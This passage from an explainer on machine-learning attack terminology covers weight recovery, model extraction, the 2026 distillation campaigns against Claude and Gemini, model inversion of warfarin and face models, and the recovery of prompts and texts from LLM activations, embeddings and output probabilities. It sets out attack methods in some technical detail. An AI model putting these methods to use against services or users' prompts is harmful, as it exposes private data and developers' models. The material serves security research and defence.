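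This process trains the copy only to match the target's answers, not its weights, and different weights can produce the same answers, as with the rescaled units in the previous section. If the copy has a different architecture, its weights don't correspond one to one with the target's. The copy's weights also depend on chance, because training starts from random weights and uses the examples in random order, and graphics processors can make slightly different rounding errors each time.

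Jagielski and colleagues measured how much chance affects whether a retrained copy matches its target. They assumed an attacker had the target's training data and every training setting, and repeatedly trained classifiers of clothing pictures. The copies agreed with the target on 93.4 percent of test pictures when the random choices differed. Agreement was 93.7 percent when the starting weights and the order of examples were the same, so that only the processor's behaviour varied. On random noise, agreement fell to 60.2 and 65.7 percent respectively, so copies that behaved like the target on clothing often differed from it on other inputs.

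*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* cites 93.4 percent as the maximum fidelity for such a well-informed attacker. This is too general, because the figure comes from a single task on which the models were only about 90 percent accurate. In another experiment, Jagielski's team trained a copy of a house-number classifier using 4,000 queries and the target's training pictures without their labels. The copy agreed with the target on 97.61 percent of test pictures.

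Training an imitation also works on models far too large for weight recovery. The same researchers trained an imitation of a 193-million-weight image classifier with about 130,000 queries, slightly fewer than they needed to recover 12,500 weights directly. The classifier's developers had trained it on a billion Instagram images. The imitation named the right object in 64.5 percent of test photographs, compared with 84.2 percent for the original. But the same network reached 62.5 percent when the team trained it on the photographs' ordinary labels instead, so the queries added only two percentage points.

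The two methods also work together. One copy made by Jagielski's team had errors in its recovered weights and agreed with its target only 80 percent of the time. The team kept the first-layer weights they had solved for and trained the rest of the network, which raised the agreement to 99.75 percent.

### Why no name has stuck

Jagielski and colleagues and Oliynyk and colleagues each provide part of the answer to why weight recovery has no settled name, though neither group asks the question. Oliynyk and colleagues report that the vast majority of papers are about training a substitute model. Their classification of query-based attacks lists 8 papers on stealing weights and 50 on copying behaviour, with 3 in both groups. They also reclassify papers that present an attack as stealing behaviour when it recovers weights.

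The survey's wording shows how easily behaviour stealing and weight recovery are confused. It describes Jagielski's work as limited to "behaviour stealing of neural networks", but later lists a weight-recovery attack from the same work under stolen weights.

Readers probably came to associate "model extraction" with the kind of attack they met most often, though nobody appears to have tested this. Researchers working on weight recovery then had to add a word of their own, and they came from fields with different vocabularies. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) borrowed from codebreaking and wrote of "cryptanalytic extraction". The 2026 papers on attention, whose approach comes from learning theory, use "learning with queries", which would suggest ordinary training to most readers.

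Hardware researchers often prefer "reverse engineering". *SNIFF* (2020) uses it in its subtitle for an attack that deliberately causes errors in a network's calculations and learns from the results. The paper repeats the finding that exact extraction is impossible for many networks, but limits it to attackers who see only fault-free outputs. Lowd and Meek were already using "reverse engineering" in 2005, so it might have become the general name, but Krishna and Papernot also use it, in quotation marks, for training an imitation of a model.

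Many of the competing names describe a method. Oliynyk and colleagues call Lowd and Meek's technique a "witness-finding attack" because it starts by looking for two inputs that differ in one feature and receive different labels. Such a pair reveals the sign of that feature's weight, and further queries reveal the relative sizes of the other weights. The technique takes at least 11 queries per weight, whereas "equation-solving attacks", such as the one on the clinic's model, take between one and four. Both recover the model's weights, but neither name refers to them. "Model stealing" and "knockoff" emphasise the harm to the owner without specifying what the attacker took.

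Jagielski's paper uses "weight recovery" as a heading, but only for the step of an attack that works out a hidden unit's weights up to a common sign. It treats "sign recovery" and "final layer extraction" as separate steps, and calls the whole approach "direct recovery" or "direct extraction". The plainest name was therefore already in use in 2019, in a paper that later researchers often cite, but with a narrower meaning.

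"Extraction" has also spread beyond models and training data. "Prompt extraction", for example, means getting a chatbot to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives it before a conversation starts.

### Taking the file itself

Outside machine learning research, "model theft" often suggests an intruder or a disloyal employee who copies the file containing the weights. Security specialists call the unauthorised transfer of data out of a system "exfiltration", and they can use the word for weights as well as customer records. "Weight theft" is a clear name for taking the file, but in weight recovery the attacker never obtains that file.

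Someone who steals the model file gets every weight at its original scale and in its original order, which is more than any attacker can learn from a ReLU network's outputs. Theft and recovery also need different defences. Limiting queries or rounding outputs makes weight recovery harder but doesn't protect the file, and encrypting the file doesn't stop a customer from calculating the weights from the model's outputs. Side-channel attacks are harder to classify because the attacker may have the device that stores the weights. Inferring the weights from the device's power consumption is recovery, but reading them directly from its memory is theft.

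According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), hackers used to break into companies to steal trade secrets, whereas a customer with legitimate access can now try to "clone" some of a model's abilities. The tracker uses "data exfiltration" when discussing hacking operations and "model extraction" for cloning, by which it means training a new model on the old one's answers. Weight recovery is neither a break-in nor this kind of training, so it falls outside the contrast.

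### "Distillation attacks" in 2026

The Google report, published on February 12, 2026, uses "model extraction attacks" and "distillation attacks" for the same activity. It describes one campaign in which someone used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Google's model Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. The prompts covered many kinds of task in languages other than English, and Google concluded that the aim was to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in those languages.

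Google's researchers do not always treat model extraction and distillation as the same thing. In one place they write of "model extraction and subsequent knowledge distillation", as if extraction meant collecting the answers and distillation meant the training that follows. They also say that such attacks do not threaten the confidentiality of AI services, although Jagielski and colleagues define model extraction as an attack on a model's confidentiality. Google is reassuring ordinary users of its services, while Jagielski's team is referring to the owner's secrets.

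Other organisations settled on "distillation". In a February 2026 memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on American models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. That same month, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, chose "adversarial distillation" in its *Adversarial Distillation* and contrasted it with "authorized" distillation.

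Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detailed description of such attacks. The company counted more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to the Chinese company MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. During its campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic writes about extracting Claude's "capabilities" but never uses the term "model extraction".

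Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that a White House memo in April accused mostly China-based actors of running industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. In September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a similar accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had named, and said the companies' tactics included extracting a model's step-by-step reasoning.

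| Source | Name for the activity | What the copier extracts | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February | model extraction or distillation attacks | information for training a new model | over 100,000 prompts in one campaign |
| Anthropic, February | distillation attacks | capabilities | over 16 million exchanges |
| White House memo, April | campaigns to distil models | capabilities | tens of thousands of proxy accounts |
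| NSA, CISA and FBI, September | industrial-scale distillation campaigns | functionalities and capabilities | billions of tokens |

The figures count different things and do not show how much the copiers gained. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026), who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations "pure slander". Uren adds that distillation attacks are "also known as model extraction attacks". Google uses the term this way too, and researchers commonly use it to mean copying a model's behaviour, but none of the campaigns that Google and Anthropic describe in their February reports involved working out weights.

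Even "copying behaviour" is too narrow a description of some of these campaigns. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria so that the grades could guide another model's training. A model trained this way learns to write answers that Claude would rate highly, and need not imitate Claude's own. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) observes that people now use "distillation" broadly enough to include using a stronger model as a judge.

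The word "attack" is controversial because distillation is also an ordinary training method. Anthropic itself calls it legitimate and notes that AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, and Google sells distillation as a cloud service. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls "distillation attacks" a horrible term in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. He accepts that the Claude and GPT terms of service generally forbid customers to build competing language models with these platforms, but says that companies have largely not enforced this rule. He also notes that Nvidia trained its Nemotron models largely on the outputs of Chinese models. LawAI reports that Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies".

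Lambert also doubts that the volume of collected answers is a good measure of their value. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he writes that training on another model's outputs sometimes makes the student model worse, for reasons researchers find hard to predict.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new defences cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. It defines distillation attacks as covert, industrial-scale campaigns to replicate one model's capabilities in another without the original developer's authorisation. By this definition, if two companies trained the same model on the same answers, only the one without permission would be carrying out an attack.

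## What did "model inversion" first mean, and does it reveal training data?

In their 2014 warfarin study, Fredrikson and colleagues used the term "model inversion" for working out a hidden feature of someone's record, which researchers now often call attribute inference. In 2015, three members of the team also used it for generating a typical face from a person's name, and later researchers applied it to attempts to reconstruct training data. Researchers still disagree about whether such attacks reveal anything about the people in the training data that isn't equally true of similar people outside it.

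### Inferring a genetic marker from a dose

The right dose of warfarin can be ten times higher for one patient than for another. Too little risks a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, affect how much a patient needs. Together with age and height, they account for 54 percent of the variation in dose. Medical researchers therefore fit models that predict the dose from a patient's genes, background and medical history. They often publish the model but keep the patients' records private. Fredrikson's team wanted to know whether the model alone could expose a patient's genes.

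The team used records that an international consortium had collected at 21 sites in nine countries. The records were public, without names, so they served as a stand-in for a private dataset. The team fitted a linear regression to data from 2,644 patients and held back data from another 853 for testing. The regression predicts the dose as a weighted sum of the features.

In one version of the attack, the attacker knows the patient's final dose, age, race, height and weight, as well as the model's typical error and how common each value of each feature is. In another, the attacker knows everything in the patient's record except the two genes.

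The attacker lists every candidate record x that agrees with the known features, and gives each one a weight:

weight(x) = π(y, f(x)) · p1(x1) · p2(x2) · … · pd(xd)

Here y is the patient's actual dose and f(x) is the dose the model predicts for the candidate. The term π(y, f(x)) is the probability that a patient needs y when the model predicts f(x). For a linear regression, this probability follows a bell curve whose width depends on the model's typical error. Each p is the share of people who have the candidate's value for that feature. If several features are unknown, the attacker adds up the weights of all candidates with the same genetic variant, then picks the variant with the largest total.

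Suppose a patient takes 25 mg a week and only the VKORC1 variant is unknown. It can be G/G, A/G or A/A. With invented figures and a typical error of 8 mg, the calculation looks like this:

| Variant | Share of people | Predicted dose | Fit with 25 mg (1 = perfect) | Share × fit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 0.36 | 42 mg | 0.10 | 0.04 | 7% |
| A/G | 0.34 | 32 mg | 0.68 | 0.23 | 42% |
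| A/A | 0.30 | 22 mg | 0.93 | 0.28 | 51% |

The attacker guesses A/A, the rarest of the three, and has about an even chance of being right. Multiplying the shares assumes the features are independent. Fredrikson's team showed that, if they are, no other method using the same information would make fewer mistakes on average.

Guessing the most common VKORC1 variant for everyone would have been right for 36 percent of the real patients. The attack was right for up to 58 percent, about five percentage points below a model the team had trained specifically to predict the variant. For CYP2C9, neither the attack nor the purpose-built model did better than always guessing the most common variant, which was right 75 percent of the time.

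The team also ran the attack on the patients they had held back. It was more accurate on patients in the training data, by three percentage points for VKORC1 and 1.5 points for CYP2C9. A small gap persisted when they split the patients 100 different ways, so the model leaked something about the people it was trained on. But the attack would have achieved most of its 22-point improvement over guessing on patients the model had never seen.

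### Searching for a face

In 2015 Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart kept the name and tried the same algorithm on two decision trees that BigML customers had published. One came from a survey about how Americans like their steak, which also asked whether respondents had ever cheated on a partner, and the other from a survey of marital happiness that asked about watching pornographic films. When the algorithm guessed "yes" to the sensitive question, it was right 86 percent of the time for the first survey but only 39 percent for the second.

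The three researchers then designed a better attack for trees that anyone could download. A downloaded tree showed how many training respondents had followed each path, and these counts helped the attacker infer which combinations of answers had occurred together. Every "yes" guess the attack made was correct for both surveys, but it guessed "yes" so rarely that it found only 21 percent of the people who had answered "yes" in the first survey and 0.7 percent in the second. Its "yes" guesses were correct much less often for people outside the training data. The trees therefore exposed their own respondents in a way that the warfarin model barely did.

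Because nobody can try every possible photograph, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart replaced the original algorithm with a search when they turned to face recognition. The attacker knows only a name that the model can recognise, and looks for the image x that gets the highest confidence for that name. This is the same as minimising the cost

c(x) = 1 − f_name(x),

where f_name(x) is the model's confidence that x shows the named person. The search starts from a black image. At each step the attacker calculates the gradient ∇c(x), which describes how the cost would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and adjusts all the pixels to lower the cost:

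new x = x − 0.1 · ∇c(x)

The attacker repeats this up to 5,000 times, stopping early if the cost no longer falls.

A model of two-pixel images shows what the search finds. The pixels have brightnesses x1 and x2 between 0 and 1, and the model's confidence that an image shows Ann is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = 3·x1 − 2·x2. The black image (0, 0) gets a confidence of 0.5. Brightening the first pixel raises the confidence and brightening the second lowers it, so the search ends at (1, 0), with a confidence of 0.95. If Ann's training photographs were (0.7, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4), the model would give them only 0.85 and 0.73. The search has found an exaggerated version of what distinguishes Ann from everyone else, rather than either photograph. A synthetic input of this kind is called a class representative.

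How much a class representative reveals depends on the class. If the class is "cat" and the model learned it from thousands of cats, the representative may not resemble any of them. In a face-recognition model, each class is usually one person, so anything typical of the class is also typical of that person.

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart trained three models to recognise 40 people from seven photographs of each person. They then paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to match each reconstructed face to one of five photographs or say that the person was not there. The person was among the five in 80 percent of the trials. In a tenth of the trials, the researchers showed a real photograph instead of a reconstruction, to check how well the workers could match faces.

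The clearest faces came from the simplest model, a softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to many classes. Workers were right about these faces 75 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for random guessing. When the person was among the five photographs, they were right up to 87 percent of the time. The other two models had hidden layers and recognised people more accurately, but the faces reconstructed from them were fainter or blurrier, though workers still did at least twice as well as chance. Reconstruction took 1.4 seconds for the softmax model and 11 to 22 minutes for the others.

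The photographs shown to the workers were not in the training data, so a correct answer meant that the reconstruction looked like the person, but not necessarily like any photograph used to train the model.

### One name for two attacks

By the end of 2015, "model inversion" covered two attacks that need different information and produce different results.

| | Attribute inference | Making a class representative |
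|---|---|---|
| Attacker starts with | most of one person's record and the true outcome | a class label, such as a name |
| Method | try each possible value of the missing feature | search for the input with the highest confidence |
| Result | one missing feature, such as a genetic marker | a complete synthetic input, such as a face |
| Success means | the guess is correct | people recognise the person |

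Later researchers separated the two attacks but disagreed about which should keep the name. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) uses "model inversion" when the attacker knows everything about a record except one sensitive feature. Two of its authors, Fredrikson and Jha, had helped coin the term. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) instead calls the attack on faces "model inversion" and the attack on missing features "attribute inference". OpenDP's *CS208 Annotated Bibliography*, a reading list for a course on data privacy, also files the 2014 paper under attribute inference, although that paper introduced the term "model inversion".

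Some authors still use a single definition for both. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, a review of AI security, defines model inversion as reconstructing "features of its training data" from a model's output scores, and gives a face and a set of genetic markers as examples. A tutorial by the software company Posit (2020) cites the 2014 paper for reconstructing the input someone gave a system, which is a different attack from either.

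### Reconstructing training data

Jayaraman and Evans say the 2015 attack on faces aimed to retrieve the actual training images. The experiment did not go that far, but their description matches the third meaning of "model inversion", which became common with attacks on deep networks.

The 2015 search treats every pixel as independent, and most combinations of pixels look like noise. *The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2020) reports that earlier attempts to invert neural networks had failed to produce convincing results, even for simple architectures. The paper introduced the "generative model-inversion attack", which uses a learned image prior, a model of what realistic images look like.

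The prior usually comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained together on public photographs. One of them, the generator G, turns a short list of random numbers, z, into an image. The other, the discriminator, tries to tell these images from real photographs, and the generator improves by learning to fool it. Once the generator produces realistic faces, the attacker searches for the list z that maximises

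f_name(G(z)).

This search covers far fewer images. A 64-by-64-pixel colour image consists of 12,288 numbers, but a generator might produce it from a list of only 100. Nearly every such list produces something that looks like a face, and the search uses the target model's confidence to move towards the named person's face.

Chen, Kahla and colleagues, in *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (2021), designed a GAN specifically for inversion, to draw more useful information from the public images. Kahla, Chen and colleagues, in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (2022), showed that the attacker doesn't need confidence values. Their attack checks which label the model gives to each of several points on a sphere and uses the results to estimate the direction of the centre of the target class. In their tests on face recognition, it outperformed an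 earlier black-box attack and came close to a white-box one.

Chen's team define model inversion as reconstructing training data from a model's parameters. But an attack that searches for the centre of a class is still looking for a class representative, though a more realistic one. Kahla's team write that their images reproduce the "semantics" of the private training data, which is a weaker result than recovering a particular photograph. The third meaning therefore describes the researchers' goal more than a new kind of search.

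A realistic result is also weak evidence of a leak. The generator has learned from public photographs how skin, hair and eyes look, and it adds these details whether or not the target model reveals them. Only the features that distinguish the named person from other people have to come from the target model.

### How do researchers score a reconstructed face?

Paying people to judge thousands of images is expensive, so researchers usually score generative attacks automatically. They train a second classifier, the evaluation model, to recognise the same people. The attack accuracy is the percentage of reconstructed faces that this model assigns to the intended person.

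This score has two weaknesses. First, neural networks sometimes recognise a person in an image where a human wouldn't, because the image contains patterns the network relies on. If the target and evaluation models learned from the same photographs, they may rely on some of the same patterns, and the evaluation model will then count a failure as a success. Using a different architecture for the evaluation model reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Second, even a correct match only identifies the person. An evaluation model that recognises Ann in any picture cannot show whether the attack recovered one of the pictures of her in the training data.

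Comparing the result with actual training images also requires a baseline. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* reports that attackers have recovered handwritten digits with more than 90 percent structural similarity, a measure that compares the local patterns of two images. But many people write the digit 1 in almost the same way, so a typical 1 will closely resemble some training image even if the attacker has recovered none. A fairer test would also compare the result with images of the same class that were not in the training data. If it resembled those just as closely, the attacker would have learned about the class rather than a particular record.

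### Is attribute inference only a correlation?

The main objection to calling attribute inference a leak of training data rests on the same comparison. A useful dosing model has to capture the real relationship between genes and dose, and anyone who knows that relationship can make a good guess about the genes of a patient who never gave the clinic any data.

In 2016 the computer scientist Frank McSherry published a blog post that OpenDP lists as a response to inference attacks on machine learning. In 2021 a group of privacy and cryptography experts stated the general objection in the title of their reply, *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, which was part of a dispute about the US census.

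Yeom and colleagues turned the objection into a measurement. They define an attack's advantage as the probability of a correct guess for a record from the training data, minus the probability of a correct guess for a record from the general population. They then calculated it for the 2014 attack in a simple case, where the hidden feature has two equally common values and the model's errors follow a bell curve:

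advantage = ½ · [erf(τ / (2√2·σS)) − erf(τ / (2√2·σD))]

Here τ is the feature's influence, or how much it changes the model's prediction. The typical error is σS for people in the training data and σD for everyone else. The function erf gives the share of a bell curve that lies within a given distance of its centre. The following values, calculated from the formula, are for a drug measured in milligrams.

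| Influence of the feature | Typical error, training data | Typical error, other people | Correct guesses, training data | Correct guesses, other people | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | 5 mg | 5 mg | 84% | 84% | 0 points |
| 10 mg | 5 mg | 10 mg | 84% | 69% | 15 points |
| 0 mg | 5 mg | 10 mg | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 60 mg | 5 mg | 10 mg | almost 100% | 99.9% | 0.1 points |

In the first row, the attacker guesses correctly for 84 percent of people, but the advantage is zero because being in the training data doesn't affect the attacker's accuracy. An advantage appears only when the model overfits, predicting its training data better than new data. Even then, the advantage disappears if the feature has no influence, which leaves nothing to infer, or a very large influence, which exposes everybody, in the training data or not.

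Yeom and colleagues tested this on data from 4,819 warfarin patients. The attack had an advantage, which grew as the models overfitted more. But on film ratings from 2,416 Netflix users, none of their attacks could effectively infer whether someone had rated a particular film.

This measure differs from the one in the 2014 paper, which mainly compared the attack with guessing without the model. Yeom and colleagues considered a similar comparison but set it aside, because a model that captures a general trend more accurately would appear to violate its training subjects' privacy more. The answer depends on the baseline, since for VKORC1 the warfarin attack gained up to 22 percentage points over guessing but three over its results on patients outside the training data.

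### Filling in the blanks without the model

Jayaraman and Evans asked whether the attacker needs the model at all. Since the 1970s, statisticians have filled in missing entries in survey data using the entries they do have, a method called imputation. If people of a certain age, occupation and native country usually belong to one ethnic group, a statistician can guess the ethnicity of the next such person without using the model.

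They first compared imputation with several published attacks, using hospital and census records. In three of the four settings, three of the attacks were less accurate than always guessing the most common value. Only one attack consistently beat this rule. It combined the model's confidence with imputation and was about as accurate as imputation alone.

Average accuracy can hide a serious risk to a few people, so Jayaraman and Evans designed a second test. They trained a neural network on 50,000 hospital records to predict which operation a patient had. The attacker has 10,000 of these records with the patients' ethnicity removed, and some complete records of other patients from the same population. From the 10,000, the attacker tries to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic. About 28 percent of patients in the data were Hispanic, so about 28 of 100 random picks would be correct.

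| Share of the 100 picks that were right | 5,000 other records | 500 other records | 50 other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, without the model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Black-box attack | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| White-box attack | 64% | 51% | 50% |

When the attacker had 5,000 other records, access to the model made no clear difference. With only 50, imputation did no better than random picks, while the white-box attack was right half the time. The white-box attack uses the attacker's own records to find the ten units in the network whose outputs correlate most strongly with Hispanic ethnicity, then ranks the targets by how strongly those units respond.

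The result supports both sides. The model helped a poorly informed attacker a great deal, but it mostly revealed information about the population. Jayaraman and Evans report that the risk was the same for people inside and outside the training data.

They do not conclude that the attack is harmless. They cite Graham Cormode, who has studied how attackers use population statistics, for the view that such an inference should count as a privacy risk whenever the model makes a guess about an individual more accurate, whether or not that individual was in the training data. If an employer correctly guesses someone's ethnicity or illness, that person has little reason to care which records made the guess possible. Calling the inference ordinary science also assumes that the correlation is public knowledge, but a hospital's private records may contain correlations that nobody has published.

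Some definitions rule out this broader view. *Algorithms that remember*, an article on model inversion and data protection law, describes inversion as recovering features of people in the training data, with more accurate results for those people than for others. The warfarin attack meets this condition, since it was a few percentage points more accurate for people in the training data. The white-box attack on hospital records does not meet it, although it helped a poorly informed attacker far more than imputation did.

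The distinction also affects which defences work. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single record changes the model much. A smaller value of the parameter ε means more noise and a stronger guarantee. Yeom and colleagues prove that an attacker's advantage, as they measure it, is at most e^ε − 1. That is about 11 percentage points for ε = 0.1, but more than 100 for ε = 1, which guarantees nothing. The limit also applies only to the difference between people inside and outside the training data, and Jayaraman and Evans found that differentially private training did not stop their attack.

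In the 2014 study, by contrast, strong differential privacy protected the patients' genes. With ε = 1, the attack's accuracy for VKORC1 was only about five percentage points above guessing. The two results are compatible, because moderate noise can hide individual records while preserving the correlation between gene and dose, and heavier noise also destroys the correlation. A dosing model without that correlation is of little use to a doctor. When Fredrikson's team simulated clinical trials, the private models with ε of 5 or less raised the risk of death and other serious harm to as much as 1.26 times the risk when every patient got the same starting dose.

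## What else do research papers call inversion?

The attacks called "model inversion" in 2014 and 2015 used a finished model to learn about the people in its training data, or about people like them. Researchers also use "inversion" for attacks on data that a model only processes, such as a question a user types into a chatbot. In most of these attacks, the attacker can download the model or query it freely, and is after somebody else's input. The attacker works backwards from a by-product of the calculation, such as an intermediate result or a list of probabilities. Gradient inversion targets training data, but it uses updates sent during training instead of the finished model.

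### Inputs from intermediate values

A phone or camera may be too weak to run a whole model. In split computing, the device runs the first few layers and sends the resulting numbers, called activations, to a server that runs the rest. The photograph stays on the device, but the activations can reveal it. Suppose the device has a single layer that turns two pixel values into

a = 2·x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2,

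and sends a = 7 and b = 2. A server that knows the layer's weights can add the two equations to get 3·x1 = 9, so x1 = 3 and x2 = 1.

Real layers are nonlinear and discard some information, so an attacker who knows the weights usually searches for an input that produces matching activations. An attacker who doesn't know the weights can collect inputs and their activations, then train a second network to turn activations back into inputs. *Practical Defences Against Model Inversion Attacks for Split Neural Networks* (2021) calls this "model inversion", though it considers only data that people submit after training. *Privacy Vulnerability of Split Computing to Data-Free Model Inversion Attacks* (2021) uses the same name for an attack by someone who knows the device's part of the model but has none of its training data. In split learning, the device and the server also train the model in this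 divided way, and the activations then come from training examples.

Several people can also run a large language model together, with each participant running some consecutive layers and passing the activations to the next. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies a participant who does the calculation correctly but keeps a copy of the activations. The model is public, so the attacker knows all its weights. The attack first adjusts an invented input until its activations resemble the recorded ones, which narrows down the likely tokens at each position of the prompt. It then chooses the tokens that fit best.

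When Llama-65B was split among four participants, the last participant recovered 88.4 percent of the tokens in prompts from one dataset, compared with 22.8 percent for the best earlier method. When Qu's team added random noise to the activations as a defence, the attack still recovered 79.5 percent.

An attacker can recover much of a prompt's exact wording from a model's deeper layers, even though one might expect those layers to keep only its general meaning. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) recovered most of a 4,112-token medical prompt from a middle layer of a Llama-3 model with 8 billion weights. The result scored 86.88 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong tokens. Their attacker could be an outside auditor whom the model's operator lets see internal values for safety checks.

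In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical reason why depth doesn't hide the prompt. They prove that transformer language models turn different prompts into different internal values, and they found no exceptions in billions of comparisons on six models. Their algorithm recovers the exact prompt in time proportional to its length. This is fast because the values at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position, so an attacker can work out one token at a time. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a ten-token prompt takes at most 320,000 tries, although there are about 10⁴⁵ possible prompts. "Invertible" in the title describes a mathematical property of the model, not an attack.

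Researchers give different histories of the name. According to *PATROL* (2023), model inversion began as a way to recover information from training data, and researchers later found that it also threatened users' inputs. Qu and colleagues write that inversion attacks originally reconstructed input images. Neither account fits the 2014 warfarin attack well.

### Text from embeddings

An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that represents a text. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so a search engine or chatbot can find relevant documents by comparing embeddings. Some organisations store only the embeddings and delete the texts, assuming that nobody can turn the numbers back into words.

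In embedding inversion, an attacker who has stolen text embeddings from a database tries to recover the original text. The attacker typically knows which model produced the embeddings and can query it, but doesn't need its weights. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) separates attacks that recover individual tokens from attacks that recover whole sentences, which can reveal more.

In the best-known method, vec2text, one network turns the stolen embedding into a first guess at the text. The attacker embeds this guess, and a second network compares the result with the stolen embedding and revises the text. The attacker repeats the correction until the guess's embedding stops getting closer to the stolen one. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), which introduced the method, reports that vec2text recovered 92 percent of 32-token texts exactly. The paper recommends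 protecting embeddings as carefully as the texts themselves.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tried vec2text on newer commercial embedding models. They trained the two networks on about 8.8 million short web passages, then tested them on 800 texts of each kind, all 60 to 80 characters long. The table gives the share of texts they recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization.

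| Embedding model | Health-related instructions | General instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base, an older open model | 14.8% | 11.1% |

The health-related texts were requests to a chatbot, not medical records. Many may have been easy to recover because they used stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". Elaasar and Lopes used different texts and settings from the 2023 experiment, so the lower figures don't show that newer embeddings are safer.

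Elaasar and Lopes trained a separate attack for each embedding model, which took one to three days on five graphics processors. Kim and colleagues' Zero2Text, described in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), avoids this training. An ordinary language model proposes sentences, and the attacker keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one. The attacker must still be able to query the victim's embedding model. *Embedding Inference Attack* calls the same attacks both "reconstruction" and "inversion", and uses a third word, "inference", in its title.

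None of these attacks depends on the embedding model's training data. The stolen embedding could represent an email written long after training ended.

### Prompts from probabilities and answers

In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked whether a language model's next-token probabilities reveal the text that came before. They took 100 Wikipedia passages and replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym. The probabilities much later in the passage still changed slightly, mostly for tokens that the model would almost never choose.

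The team then trained a network on 2.33 million prompts to reconstruct a prompt from the 32,000 next-token probabilities that a language model produces after reading it. The network exactly recovered 26.6 percent of unseen prompts given to Llama-2 7B and 23.4 percent of those given to its chat version.

If a service returns only text, an attacker can still work out the probabilities by adding biases to tokens, much as other researchers did to recover the last layer of OpenAI's models. The same kind of output can reveal either the owner's weights or somebody's prompt, depending on how the attacker analyses it. Morris and colleagues call their attack a form of model inversion, which they define as constructing an input that produces a given output. They distinguish their attack from model stealing, which targets the weights, and from earlier inversion attacks, which target the training data.

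Two years later, in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used the short hidden vector behind the last-layer attack to reduce the number of probabilities an attacker needs. Because the model computes all its probabilities from that vector, a small selection of them carries all the information in the full list. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimate that an attacker needs about 4,600 probabilities instead of 100,277. The shorter lists let them use probabilities from up to 64 steps of an answer instead of one.

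Exact recovery rose from 23 to 51 percent for Llama 2 Chat, and from 17 to 60 percent for prompts asking it to write code. The newer Llama 3 Instruct was harder to invert. Using 32 steps for both models, the team recovered 33 percent of Llama 3 Instruct's prompts and 45 percent of Llama 2 Chat's.

An attacker can also try to recover the prompt from the text of the answer. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, trained a language model to write backwards, predicting each token from the ones that follow it. They generated most of its training text with the target model, then added 400 real prompts and the target's answers to them. Given a single answer, the backwards model recovered about 65 percent of test prompts exactly for Qwen3-0.6B Chat, a small open model, but 17 percent for Llama-2 7B Chat. The test used 100 prompts, so the percentages are approximate.

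Suhail's team count an inversion as successful if it finds any prompt that leads to a similar answer. The answer "Bogotá" could follow "What is the capital of Colombia?" or "Which Colombian city has the most people?" A developer who wants to find and block prompts that cause harmful answers can use either, but an attacker who wants to know what a user asked needs the original prompt. The exact-match figures measure only how often the original prompt is recovered.

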